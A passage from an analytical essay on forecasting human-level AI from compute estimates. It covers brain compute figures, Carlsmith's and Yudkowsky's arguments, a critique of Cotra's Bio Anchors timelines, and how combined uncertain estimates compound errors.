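Shrinking the system gives a macaque, but a machine with a tenth of the compute can also run the original program more slowly. A brain that needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs 3.6×10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour. A machine running at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s can do the same operations in ten hours and arrive at the same answer.

Carlsmith gives three examples of tasks that a human brain can do, each with a time limit. The machine's times follow from its speed:

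| Task | Time limit for a person | Time at a tenth of the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Solve a complex software problem | 1 hour | 10 hours |
| Get a perfect score on problems from the Putnam, a mathematics competition for students | 6 hours | 60 hours |
| Review a paper submitted to *Nature* as well as an average reviewer | 1 week | 10 weeks |

In each case the slow machine's work would be as good as the person's, but whether it has done the task depends on whether the deadline is part of it. An editor at *Nature* might accept a ten-week wait, but the Putnam exam would end before the machine finished. In conversation, where people produce three or four word-pieces a second, the machine would produce one about every three seconds. It would be too slow to drive a car.

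When work has no tight deadline, the machine gets through more than a tenth of what an employee does, because it doesn't need to rest. A week has 168 hours, and a full-time employee works about 40 of them. A machine that thinks at a tenth of human speed all week does 42% as much work as the employee. The graphics card, at a twelfth of human speed, does 35% as much. Ten such machines would do the work of about four people, and if the program divides well among them, they could run one mind at full speed. The remaining obstacle would then be the price of the hardware, which falling prices would remove in time.

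Level can depend on speed. Extra time won't enable a macaque to prove a theorem, but many current AI systems give better answers when they reason at length. Under a deadline, such a system running at a tenth of the speed can do only a tenth as much reasoning, so its answer will often be worse unless the deadline is extended to match.

"Human-level, but ten times slower" is therefore a sensible description of a possible machine. It fits our imaginary machine better than it fits the real card, which has too little memory to hold even a current leading model.

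### Could better software make up for it?

So far the comparison has assumed that the machine must do about as much computing as the brain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks this is plainly false. He argues that people who really understood how minds work could build a mind at least as powerful as ours with fewer operations per second than the brain uses. He gives three main reasons.

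The brain makes up for slow neurons by running many of them in parallel. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so in the time it takes to recognise something, the brain can take at most about a hundred sequential steps. The graphics card's clock ticks 2.5 billion times a second. A fast machine can do a thousand parallel jobs one after another with the same total computation, but adding parts to a slow machine doesn't speed up a long chain of steps that each depend on the last. Yudkowsky compares the brain to a computer that has to operate a spreadsheet at 100 steps a second. Such a computer might need a billion processors, but that wouldn't mean spreadsheets require a lot of computation.

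Neurons are also noisy. Transistors can easily imitate an imprecise device, while adding two 16-bit numbers exactly would take more synapses than transistors. Evolution also produces poor designs, especially for traits that appeared recently. Yudkowsky puts the brain's energy efficiency at roughly half a million times below the physical limit, and he expects its software for general intelligence to be less than 1% efficient. If he is right about the software and the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, then under 10¹³ FLOP/s would be enough, which is less than a tenth of what our machine has.

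The argument about energy is the weakest of these, because the energy used per operation is little evidence of how many operations a mind needs. Chips are also no more energy-efficient than the brain. Carlsmith calculates that NVIDIA's V100, a data-centre chip with about the speed of our machine, uses around a billion times the theoretical minimum energy for each FLOP, assuming each FLOP erases a single bit.

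The points about speed and noise are stronger, and Carlsmith's material supports them. In local networks of thousands of neurons, about ten variables can capture most of the activity, which suggests that many neurons do the same job to cancel out each other's errors. He also imagines someone who doesn't know how a V100 chip works estimating its compute the way people estimate the brain's. Counting one operation per transistor per clock cycle gives 2×10¹⁹ FLOP/s, about 200,000 times the chip's real speed. Estimates that count synapses could be too high for the same reason, or too low if important work goes on inside the cells.

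There are good replies to Yudkowsky too. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher whom Carlsmith consulted, expects that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the best possible and use most of its resources. If he is right about even one task, a machine that can do everything a person can needs about as much compute as the brain, however wasteful the brain is on other tasks. Carlsmith did not look into this claim, which would be hard to check because showing that a method is nearly optimal means ruling out much better ones.

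Another reply, from a commenter on Byrnes's estimate, is that graphics cards reach their peak speed only on dense blocks of numbers, where they multiply every entry, including the zeros. Each neuron connects to only a few of its neighbours, so blocks that cover the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses would have at least 10¹⁵ entries, mostly zeros. Processing them a hundred times a second takes 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a thousand times more than our machine has. In the same discussion, Byrnes told a different commenter, who had counted one operation per synapse, that a program doesn't have to copy the brain neuron by neuron. For example, where the brain marks an idea with a random pattern of active cells, a program can use a serial number. If he is right, the 10¹⁷ figure applies only to software laid out like a brain, but we can't be sure that human-level software can be laid out differently until someone writes it.

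A more practical objection is that Yudkowsky's argument is about what is possible, but a forecast predicts what people will build. Carlsmith says that once the compute is there, we know superintelligent aliens could build a human-level machine with it, but we learn very little about when humans will. He thinks the most useful figure for timelines is the compute that the first human-built systems will use, which might be well above the minimum because first attempts are usually wasteful. Yudkowsky agrees that a forecast can't rest on compute alone. He holds that the amount needed depends on how much the builders understand, and that we know almost nothing about this relationship.

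Anyone who finds him persuasive should give our machine a better than 30% chance of being fast enough in principle, though how much better is a matter of judgement. They should not call it human-level on these grounds, because the argument depends on software written by people who understand minds much better than anyone does today.

### What AI systems actually do

The most direct way to decide whether a machine is human-level is to look at its results. Scott Aaronson (2026) reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that on 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP. The problem, an algebraic relative of P versus NP, had been open since the late 1970s, and very few people could have solved it.

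In the same month, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) reported how the company's AI agents performed on everyday research work in October. Of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed an estimated 46% without help. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. An employee who failed at more than half of such tasks would soon lose the job. The overall success rate was 23% in March, so the weakness may not last. In late 2026, however, AI was far above human level in some work and clearly below it in other work.

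This pattern is hard to explain with a single compute threshold. If machines became human-level at some number of FLOP/s, the abilities should arrive more or less together. A shortage of compute also doesn't seem to be the main reason for the failures, since OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. The agents may lack knowledge of the company's own systems or lose track during long jobs, and a faster machine alone wouldn't fix either problem.

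It makes more sense to use a separate compute threshold for each task. A machine that does one operation a second beats nearly everyone at multiplying ten-digit numbers. A model the size of Whisper needs roughly 10¹¹ FLOP/s to transcribe speech as fast as a person talks, which is a ten-thousandth of Carlsmith's central figure. Nobody knows the threshold for serving code, because no existing software does it reliably at any speed.

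Let *C*(*t*, *S*) be the least compute with which software *S* does task *t* as well as a person in the time allowed. If human-level means able to do every task on a list, the threshold is the largest value of *C*(*t*, *S*) on that list. The threshold therefore depends on the list, the time allowed and the software. Adding one hard task can raise it tenfold, a better program can lower it, and a program that can't do one of the tasks at all has no threshold. Carlsmith's compute requirement is an attempt to set an upper limit on the threshold for the best possible software. That makes it a reasonable figure for planning, but we should not expect anything in particular to happen when a machine reaches it.

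Carlsmith asks for enough compute to do any task that some human brain can do, but does not require a single system that is ready to do all of them as well as the best humans. A forecaster who expects one system to match both a leading physicist and a leading novelist is asking for more, and that system may need more compute and memory.

### When the label is fair

Because the threshold depends so much on the tasks and the software, "human-level" should describe what a system has done. It is fair to call a machine human-level when a system running on it does a stated list of tasks, including routine ones, about as well as people do and in a stated amount of time. The label then depends on meeting this standard, even for a machine with a hundredth of the brain's estimated compute or ten times that estimate. If the system needs ten times as long as a person, it is human-level but slow, and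 whoever describes it should say so.

When no such system exists, compute can justify saying only that the machine might be fast enough, and anyone who says so should give the odds. For a machine at a tenth of the median requirement, the odds are about one in six if the spread is one order of magnitude, and a little under one in three if it is two. Someone who accepts Yudkowsky's argument can give higher odds but should name the argument, since the brain estimate alone doesn't support them. In either case, it isn't fair to describe the machine as "roughly equal to a brain", because being unsure how large the gap is doesn't justify claiming that there is no gap.

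## Turning orders of magnitude into years

Anyone who says that the graphics card has a twelfth of Carlsmith's central figure soon faces the question of when a card will have all of it. Suppose compute grows by the same factor *g* every year. After *t* years a buyer gets *g*ᵗ times as much, so a gap of *G* closes when *g*ᵗ = *G*. Taking logarithms of both sides gives the conversion:

years = log₁₀(gap) ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth factor)

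The first logarithm is the gap in orders of magnitude. The second is the number of orders of magnitude gained each year.

The RTX 4090 falls short of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s by a factor of 12, or 1.08 orders of magnitude. John Crox's *Takeoff Speeds Update* (2025) uses Epoch AI figures in which AI hardware becomes 35 to 60% more cost-effective each year. At 35%, or 0.13 orders of magnitude a year, closing the gap takes about eight years. At 60%, it takes about five. A card at the RTX 4090's price would then reach 10¹⁵ FLOP/s between about 2027 and 2030. Reaching Byrnes's limit of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s would take only five to eight months at the same rates.

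A forecast has to use the growth rate of whatever is in short supply. The compute that AI companies put into their largest training runs grows much faster than 60% a year, but mostly because the companies spend more each year, which doesn't make a card at a fixed price any faster. A forecaster who also adds algorithmic progress counts it twice, because Carlsmith's requirement already assumes the right software. If memory bandwidth is the real limit, the wait for a tenfold gain lengthens to almost 14 years, at Epoch AI's rate of one doubling every 4.1 years.

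### A half-century of possible dates

Katja Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, used this conversion to ask when the hardware for a human-level machine would become affordable. She had found that one FLOP/s cost about 10⁻¹³ dollars an hour, and that the price fell tenfold roughly every four years. She multiplied the price by five estimates of the brain's compute and compared the results with the cost of a person at $100 an hour. Three of the estimates came from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who in 2008 worked out how much compute it would take to simulate a brain at different levels of detail.

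| Brain estimate | FLOP/s | Cost per hour in 2015 | Year the cost reaches $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 3×10¹³ | $3 | about 2009 |
| Kurzweil | 10¹⁶ | $1,000 | about 2019 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, signals between neurons | 10¹⁸ | $100,000 | 2027 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrical activity inside cells | 10²² | $1 billion | 2043 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, cell chemistry | 10²⁵ | $1 trillion | 2055 |

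The range from $3 to $1 trillion spans 11.5 orders of magnitude. At four years per order of magnitude, that is 46 years, which Grace called a "half-century long haze". One of the five dates had already passed when she wrote. By the lowest estimate, the hardware for a robot revolution had been affordable for six years, but no such revolution had occurred.

The choice of price moves these dates too. Moravec thought human-level machines would make economic sense only once they cost about $1,000. Grace thought someone would build one at $1 million, because a machine that lasts three years and replaces a worker who earns $50 an hour is worth about that much. Their prices differ by three orders of magnitude, which moves the date by 12 years at her rate, regardless of how much compute the brain is estimated to use.

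Grace's rate now looks too fast. A tenfold improvement in price-performance every four years is 78% a year, well above the 35 to 60% that Crox cites. If price-performance had improved at those lower rates since 2015, running 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in 2027 would cost between about $360 and $2,700 an hour instead of $100. The same 11.5 orders of magnitude of uncertainty about the brain would also span 56 to 88 years, up to about twice as many as at Grace's rate.

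### Does fast growth make tenfold errors harmless?

There is a good argument that order-of-magnitude errors don't change timeline forecasts much. In a dialogue that Yudkowsky wrote in 2021, an imagined Hans Moravec defends the forecast in the real Moravec's 1988 book, *Mind Children*. The book estimated that the brain performs 10¹³ operations a second and predicted that supercomputers would reach that speed, and strong AI would arrive, around 2010. The imagined Moravec admits that one figure or another may be off by an order of magnitude, but points out that even two such errors in the same direction would move the date by only about seven years.

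The arithmetic is right. If compute grows by a factor of a hundred in seven years, it takes 3.5 years to grow by an order of magnitude and doubles about once a year. At that rate, the disagreement between Byrnes and Carlsmith shifts the date by 3.5 years, which is hardly worth arguing about in a forecast that looks decades ahead.

Moravec's actual dates moved by much more than seven years. By 1997 he expected computers suitable for humanlike robots in the 2020s. He had raised his brain estimate tenfold, to 10¹⁴ instructions a second, and was waiting for a $1,000 machine instead of a supercomputer costing tens of millions. Together, these changes add at least five orders of magnitude, or about 17 years at 3.5 years each, so the formula accounts for the delay fairly well. In 2009 he moved the date again, to 20 or 30 years away, this time because he thought cost reductions had slowed since 1990.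 A home computer in 2009 managed about 10,000 million instructions a second, four orders of magnitude short. Closing that gap in 20 to 30 years would take five to seven and a half years per order of magnitude.

Moravec seems to have been right about the slowdown, although Grace knew of no evidence for it when she wrote in 2015. His revised pace is equivalent to 36 to 58% a year, almost exactly the range Crox reports.

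By Moravec's own estimates, the hardware arrived on time, in the 2000s and again in the 2020s. Supercomputers passed 10¹³ operations a second before 2010. Grace converts his later brain estimate to about 3×10¹³ FLOP/s, and the RTX 4090, a graphics card sold for home computers, had nearly three times that in 2022. Strong AI did not come with the supercomputers. The AI that came in the 2020s runs mostly in data centres, and it exists because companies trained it with enormous amounts of compute, which a comparison of running speeds leaves out.

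Yudkowsky has this failure in mind when he argues that a forecast can't rest on compute alone. Moravec had a graph of available compute, but no graph of how fast people learn about algorithms and cognition, or of how much compute an AI needs at each level of that knowledge. Without those, an accurate compute graph doesn't give a date. The formula gives a negative number of years for a machine that already exceeds the requirement, as Fugaku does against Carlsmith's 10¹⁵. A negative result is a fairly clear sign that something other than compute is missing.

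Even when compute is what's missing, a tenfold error shifts a timeline by more years if growth slows. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* cites an analysis in which the price of compute halved only every 3.5 years or so over the preceding decade. At that pace one order of magnitude takes almost 12 years, and the imagined Moravec's two errors add up to 23 years instead of seven. A commenter there who works in the chip industry gives a reason to expect further slowing. The cost of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy doubles about every 25. TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, opened a $17 billion factory in 2020, and if both trends continued, one factory would cost the whole world's output by about 2080. Long before then, either factories will stop getting more expensive or chips will stop improving at the old rate.

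The argument can also go wrong if the forecaster misjudges how fast compute is growing. Cotra's forecast is the best-known example.

### The Biological Anchors report

In her 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, usually called Bio Anchors, Cotra asked when an AI project could afford the compute to train a "transformative" model. She defined this as a model that, with many copies running, would affect the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did.

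Working that out from the brain is hard, because nobody knows what counts as training one. It could mean a childhood, or it could include the evolution that produced the child. Cotra took several answers, which she called anchors, worked out the training compute that each implied with 2020 algorithms, and gave each a weight. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* summarises them:

| Anchor | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
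|---|---|---|
| Lifetime: what a brain computes from birth to age 32, with adjustments | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome: a network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3×10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution: everything animals' neurons have computed | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The last 10% went to the possibility that all of these are far too low.

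Cotra gives most of the weight to the neural network anchors. They assume that the model does about as much computation as a brain to process what a person takes in each second. This sets the size of the network, and results from existing AI systems suggest how many examples a network of that size needs. The "horizon" is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse, which is seconds for predicting the next word but might be years for running a company. Cotra let it range from one second to a billion seconds and named it as her largest source of uncertainty.

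Her combined anchors give non-negligible probability to anything from 10²⁴ to 10⁵⁰ FLOP, a range of 26 orders of magnitude, which is more than twice as wide as Grace's. She trimmed the low end a little because some existing training runs had already used that much compute.

To turn compute into dates, Cotra had to estimate how quickly projects would gain access to more compute. She assumed a rapid increase up to 2025. After that, the price of compute would halve every two and a half years, spending on the largest training run would double every two years, and better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years. She capped spending at 1% of the largest economy's output and expected the fall in prices to level off eventually. The result was a 10% chance that transformative AI would be affordable by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and a 78% chance by 2100.

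*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report* objected that she described the requirement with a distribution more than 20 orders of magnitude wide but gave each growth rate as a single number, so the final dates didn't reflect doubt about growth. That criticism was sound. The comment also gave an 80% chance that her hardware assumptions were too optimistic, but they turned out to be slightly pessimistic. Her halving time of 2.5 years is a gain of 32% a year, slightly below the range that Crox reports.

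Yudkowsky rejected the whole method, for much the same reasons he gave against Moravec. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* answers that most of his criticism is aimed at assumptions about how AI will be developed that the report explicitly doesn't make, and that an estimate of affordable compute is not the same as an all-things-considered timeline. That is a fair defence of the report, but many readers took 2052 as a forecast of when transformative AI would arrive, and people have since judged it as a forecast.

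### How much of the error was growth?

By 2026, a median in the 2050s looked much too late. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander (2026) attributes the error to the growth rate Cotra assumed. He thinks she got the hard parts right, because AI did improve mainly by using more compute, and her central anchors are about where he would still put human-level AI.

The relevant quantity is effective compute, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines as the physical compute used in training multiplied by the efficiency gain from better software. If physical compute grows 3.6-fold in a year and software efficiency triples, effective compute grows 10.7-fold, allowing for rounding. Alexander takes those figures from Epoch AI's data and says that Cotra and Tom Davidson, who extended her model in 2023, had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year.

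He counts about twelve orders of magnitude between the AI of 2020 and the requirement. Covering them takes 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year, or 12 years at 10.7-fold.

Cotra's biggest mistake was about algorithmic progress. Her assumption works out at about 30% a year, but the actual gain was about 200%. She relied mainly on one image recognition study, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate because she expected progress to be harder on a broad, difficult task than on a narrow benchmark. According to Alexander, later research suggested that algorithms improve faster on hard tasks, where there is more left to discover. Cotra had said she spent the least time on this part of the model. If she had used the 16-month figure unadjusted, her post-2025 growth would have been about 3.1-fold a year, and twelve orders of magnitude would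 have taken 24 years instead of 31.

Alexander draws on Crox's 2025 update of Davidson's model, but their figures don't quite match. The difference in actual growth is small. Crox estimates that physical compute grows four- to fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, or about 12-fold combined. Growing by twelve orders of magnitude takes about seven months longer at 10.7-fold a year than at 12-fold.

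The old rate is a bigger problem. Crox says that Davidson's original model had effective compute growing about 2.5-fold a year, not 3.6-fold. Cotra's assumptions support the lower figure, since her rates for prices, spending and algorithms after 2025 multiply to between 2.4 and 2.6. At 2.5-fold a year, growth of twelve orders of magnitude takes 30 years and ends in 2050, close to her median, whereas at 3.6-fold it ends in 2042. The match is partly luck, because she also assumes faster growth before 2025 and caps later on. Still, 3.6 also appears in Alexander's review as the growth of physical compute alone, which is suspicious. His figure for the forecasters may average in the fast early years, or it may be a coincidence or a mistake. If Crox is right, the forecasters were further off than Alexander suggests, and correcting the growth rate brings the date forward by about 18 years instead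 of 10.

Crox's results also cast doubt on the idea that growth was nearly the whole problem. Alexander writes that putting Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model gives 2030. Crox made two changes to get there, and he reports what each does alone:

| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full economic automation |
|---|---|
| None | about 2040 |
| Faster growth only | late 2034 |
| Lower compute requirement only | 2032 |
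| Both | late 2028 |

Crox's mean date across several scenarios is 2030. Lowering the requirement from 10³⁶ to 2×10³² effective FLOP moved the date further than correcting the growth rate did, but the evidence for the lower requirement is weaker. Epoch AI measures growth in compute, whereas the lower requirement combines Crox's judgement that the AI systems of 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks with Davidson's assumption that going from 1% to 100% takes six orders of magnitude. Crox says the 2.5% is hard to ground empirically.

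Others have also argued that the requirement was badly estimated. *Open Thread 422*, on Alexander's blog, highlights a comment by David Schneider-Joseph about Cotra's estimate that machine learning was about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain. She based it on comparing, for example, dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Schneider-Joseph points out that most of these comparisons have little to do with the state of AI in 2020 and would have given a similar answer 20 years earlier or later.

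*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* agrees that the requirement was seriously wrong, and adds that the way AI improves has changed. GPT-5's training probably used less than ten times as much compute as GPT-4's, whereas earlier models in the series had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Much of the recent improvement came from letting models reason for longer before answering, which uses runtime compute. If so, some of the progress came from a source that a forecast based on training compute didn't include. A commenter replied that this was a one-off gain of perhaps two years, because long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person. Alexander also thinks the gain is too small to explain an error of decades.

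Growth was clearly a large part of the error, and the best-measured part. Whether it was the main part depends on how much the requirement has really fallen, which nobody will know until a system meets it.

### Shifting a date and stretching it

The wait in years is *t* = *D* ÷ *r*, where *D* is the gap in orders of magnitude and *r* is the number of orders of magnitude gained each year. If the forecaster underestimates *D* by one, the date moves 1/*r* years later, whatever the size of the gap. If *r* is half what the forecaster thought, the wait doubles, so the delay is longer when the gap is larger.

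| Yearly growth factor | Where it comes from | One order of magnitude | Twelve | Thirteen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.35 | Hardware per dollar, low estimate | 7.7 years | 92 years | 100 years |
| 2.5 | Davidson's original model, according to Crox | 2.5 years | 30 years | 33 years |
| 3.6 | Physical training compute | 1.8 years | 22 years | 23 years |
| 10.7 | Effective training compute | 1 year | 12 years | 13 years |

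Widening the gap from twelve orders of magnitude to thirteen adds little time in the lower rows, but the choice of row makes a large difference. A gap of twelve orders of magnitude takes over 18 years longer to close at 2.5-fold annual growth than at 10.7-fold. At 10.7-fold growth, a forecaster would have to misjudge the gap by 19 orders of magnitude to be wrong by as many years.

Over a gap of one order of magnitude, though, the same mistake about growth shifts the date by only a year and a half. The input that deserves the most work therefore depends on how far away the target is. For someone asking when a graphics card will match a brain, a tenfold error in the brain estimate roughly doubles the wait or removes it. Cotra faced a gap of about twelve orders of magnitude and should have spent less time on the anchors and more on the growth rates, which is roughly what Alexander concludes.

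He also says that the choice of horizon hardly matters on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude, but that is true only when growth is fast. The short- and long-horizon anchors are five orders of magnitude apart, a gap that takes about five years to close at 10.7-fold annual growth but more than twelve at 2.5-fold.

Assuming slower growth can also move the date later. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* put the growth forecasts of superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, into Cotra's model and kept her compute requirement. They expected the price of compute to halve every 4.1 years instead of 2.5, and spending on the largest training run to double every 8.4 years instead of two. With these inputs, the chance that transformative AI would be affordable by 2070 was about 35%, compared with 50% by 2052 under Cotra's own inputs. The superforecasters also expected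 the largest training run around 2025 to cost about $35 million. Crox mentions an Epoch AI estimate of $400 million for GPT-4.5, which was released early that year. The superforecasters' starting point was therefore an order of magnitude too low, and the growth they assumed was also too slow.

### What an order of magnitude is worth now

Effective training compute grows tenfold in just under a year at the growth rates in Alexander's 2026 review. The same gain would take 1.8 years from physical compute alone, or 2.1 years from better algorithms alone. Two people who disagree tenfold about the compute needed to train a human-level system should therefore differ by about a year in when they expect that much compute to be available, as long as current growth lasts.

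Crox expects the current growth in physical compute to be possible only until around 2030, when the data centres to train and serve the next generation of models would cost close to a trillion dollars. He attributes most of that growth to spending, which rises about 2.5-fold a year, and the rest to hardware, which improves by 35 to 60% a year. In his central scenario, growth in physical compute slows from fourfold to 2.5-fold a year by the early 2030s, and algorithmic progress slows from threefold to 2.25-fold. Together, these slower rates would still deliver an order of magnitude in only 16 months.

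Progress could slow more sharply if algorithmic gains depend on compute. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that most of the innovations it tested give small gains, adding up to less than a factor of ten, and that most of the last decade's efficiency gains came from innovations that help more as training runs get bigger. If that is right, some of the threefold yearly gain from algorithms comes from scaling up, and would fade if the scaling stopped. Suppose spending levels off in 2030, hardware keeps improving by 35% a year, and algorithmic progress drops to the 30% a year that Cotra assumed. Effective compute would then grow about 1.75-fold a year, and each order of magnitude would take about four years.

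When the growth rate changes partway, we have to apply the formula in stages. A gap of six orders of magnitude at the end of 2026 closes in a little under six years if growth stays at 10.7-fold a year. If growth drops to 1.75-fold after four years, the first stage covers 4.1 orders of magnitude and the other 1.9 take almost eight more years, so the date moves from 2032 to 2038. A tenfold error in the requirement then shifts the date by four years, because the extra order of magnitude falls in the slow stage. For targets that we will reach well before the slowdown, the same error shifts the date by only about a year.

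Growth could also speed up if AI systems do more of the research that improves them, and forecasts are very sensitive to this. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) puts the full automation of coding three to five years later than the same group's previous model, largely because the group now expects AI to speed up research less before that point. That revision is as large as the difference a three- to fivefold range of growth rates would make over a short gap, and larger than the difference a tenfold change in the compute requirement would make at today's growth rate.

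## Combining several uncertain figures

A forecaster who is unsure how fast compute grows is usually also unsure how much compute is required and how much of a machine's peak speed real software would use. All of these errors affect the forecast date. Many forecasts get the range of dates wrong because they either ignore the uncertainty and multiply the central figures, or assume that every figure is off by its full amount in the same direction.

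A forecaster calculates the gap by dividing the compute required by the compute available. Both are products of several rough numbers, and a tenfold error in any of those numbers changes the gap tenfold, whether the formula multiplies or divides by it.

### Why the ranges don't simply add

Suppose a forecaster estimates the brain's compute to within two orders of magnitude, the efficiency of future software compared with the brain to within one, and the usable speed of a machine to within one. Each range has an 80% chance of containing the true value. Adding the ranges gives ±4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 10,000 in each direction.

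That is too wide. The total is off by four orders of magnitude only if all three figures are wrong by the full amount and all in the same direction. Usually some errors partly cancel. If the errors are independent and lognormal, their squares add:

combined range = √(2² + 1² + 1²) = √6 ≈ 2.4

The combined 80% range is therefore about ±2.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 280 either way. A range of ±4 orders of magnitude would contain the true value about 96% of the time.

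Squaring gives the widest range most of the influence on the total. Learning the machine's usable speed exactly would shrink the total only from ±2.4 to ±2.2, while halving the range for the brain would shrink it to ±1.7. A forecaster with limited time should therefore work on the input with the widest range, even if the others are easier to look up.

### Taking the favourable end every time

Someone who wants the graphics card to count as human-level could take a low value for the brain's compute, a high value for software efficiency and a high value for usable speed. Suppose each true value has a one-in-ten chance of being at least as favourable as the one chosen. Each choice is then defensible on its own, but the chance that all three true values are that favourable is much lower.

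With *n* independent inputs of equal spread, the favourable choices add up to *n* times 1.28 standard deviations (1.28 is where the tenth percentile of a bell curve lies). The spread of the total grows only with the square root of *n*. The joint result is therefore 1.28 × √*n* standard deviations from the centre:

| Inputs at their tenth percentile | Joint percentile, independent errors | Joint percentile, correlation of 0.5 | Joint percentile, fully correlated |
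|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 3.5 | 6.9 | 10 |
| Three | 1.3 | 5.8 | 10 |
| Four | 0.5 | 5.3 | 10 |

If a forecaster sets each of three independent inputs to a favourable one-in-ten value, the chance of a combined result at least that favourable is about one in 76, rather than one in ten. If each input has a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, the combined estimate is also about 42 times more favourable than the real tenth percentile.

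Errors are positively correlated when a single cause pushes them in the same direction. Byrnes and Carlsmith both start from the number of signals that pass between brain cells. If neuroscientists have that number wrong by a factor of ten, both estimates are off by a factor of ten, and averaging them doesn't reduce the error. Positive correlation widens the combined range because fewer errors cancel. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, ranges of ±2, ±1 and ±1 combine to ±3.3, and with full correlation they combine to ±4. Errors can also be negatively correlated, which narrows the range. For example, if companies respond to disappointing chips by working harder on algorithms, one error partly offsets the other.

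Choosing an optimistic value for every figure is less extreme if the figures are correlated, as the table shows. But a forecaster can't assume they are correlated just because the same optimism guided each choice. The figures must share a cause in the data or in the world, such as the signal count.

People who assess toxic-waste sites have argued for decades about the effect of combining several cautious estimates. *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments* (Burmaster and Harris, 1993) examines the US programme for cleaning up such sites. The Environmental Protection Agency wanted no more than 5 to 10% of the people potentially exposed to face a cancer risk above its target after a clean-up, but it also told assessors to use cautious values for one exposure factor after another. Burmaster and Harris argue that the resulting clean-ups protect people far more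 than the agency's goal requires. *Conservatism & Uncertainty in Risk Assessment* (1992), a working paper from Massachusetts DEP, the state's environmental regulator, had already listed "compounding conservativeness" among the common criticisms of risk assessment.

Bogen (1994), in *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*, calls the effect "creeping safety" and analyzes it mathematically, using lognormal inputs as the worked example. Its size depends on the number of inputs, their relative uncertainties, and the percentile the assessor picks. The effect can almost disappear when one input is much more uncertain than the others. If one input has a spread of two orders of magnitude and another has a spread of a fifth of an order of magnitude, setting both at the tenth percentile puts the joint result at the eighth percentile, a difference hardly worth correcting. Cullen (1994), in *Measures of Compounding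 Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, found dramatic compounding in some published risk models and much less in others.

An assessor who overstates a cancer risk errs in a direction that the public may want, but in AI forecasting it isn't obvious which direction is cautious. A government preparing for early AI might reasonably study a case in which every input favours an early date. If there are three such inputs and they are independent, it should label that case a roughly one-in-76 scenario, not one-in-ten.

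### Keeping the whole distribution

*Changing the Frame of AI Futurism* (Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues, 2009) describes The Uncertain Future, a web tool for combining uncertain estimates that researchers at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute built that year. Users drew a probability curve for each of several questions, such as how long Moore's law would last, how much computation it takes to model a brain, and whether a nuclear war or another disaster would interrupt research. They could see experts' views beside each question and adopt them where they had none of their own. The program then worked out what the answers implied together.

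For the brain question, users could load ready-made curves based on earlier writers. The curve for Kurzweil was centred at 10¹⁴·⁵ operations a second, with a spread of one order of magnitude. The curve for Bostrom was centred almost five orders of magnitude higher, at 10¹⁹·³, with a spread of three orders. If we treat these operations as FLOP, the graphics card has a 28% chance of being fast enough on the first curve and about 4% on the second.

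Rayhawk and colleagues report that for many users, the "mainline" scenario, the course of events they thought most likely at each point, had less than half of their total probability. This happens because the probabilities multiply. Someone who is 80% sure of each of five independent answers should be only 33% sure of all five. Most people find it easier to imagine one story than the many ways it could go wrong, and Rayhawk and colleagues blame this habit for the confident and incompatible predictions that futurists publish. Kurzweil's 2005 book, for example, gives ranges for its predictions but no probabilities.

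The tool's main advantage was that it let two users who disagreed about the date find which question they had answered differently. It couldn't make their answers better informed, and its designers fixed the model's structure in advance.

The Fermi paradox is a good example of what goes wrong without such curves. It is the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations when the galaxy has so many stars. People usually approach it with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, including the rate at which stars form and the fraction of suitable planets on which life begins. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) shows that much of the puzzle comes from using a single number for each factor.

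"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" starts with an invented case in which nine factors multiply to give the chance of a civilisation at each star, and each factor is known only to lie between 0 and 0.2. Using the midpoint, 0.1, for every factor gives a chance of one in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance of it having none is 3.7×10⁻⁴⁴. But when a computer repeatedly picks each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time.

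The figure of 100 is correct as an average, because the average of a product of independent factors is the product of their averages. But a few runs with very large numbers of civilisations raise that average far above the median, which is only about nine. Treating 100 as known is a mistake, because a handful of low factors could easily bring the number below one.

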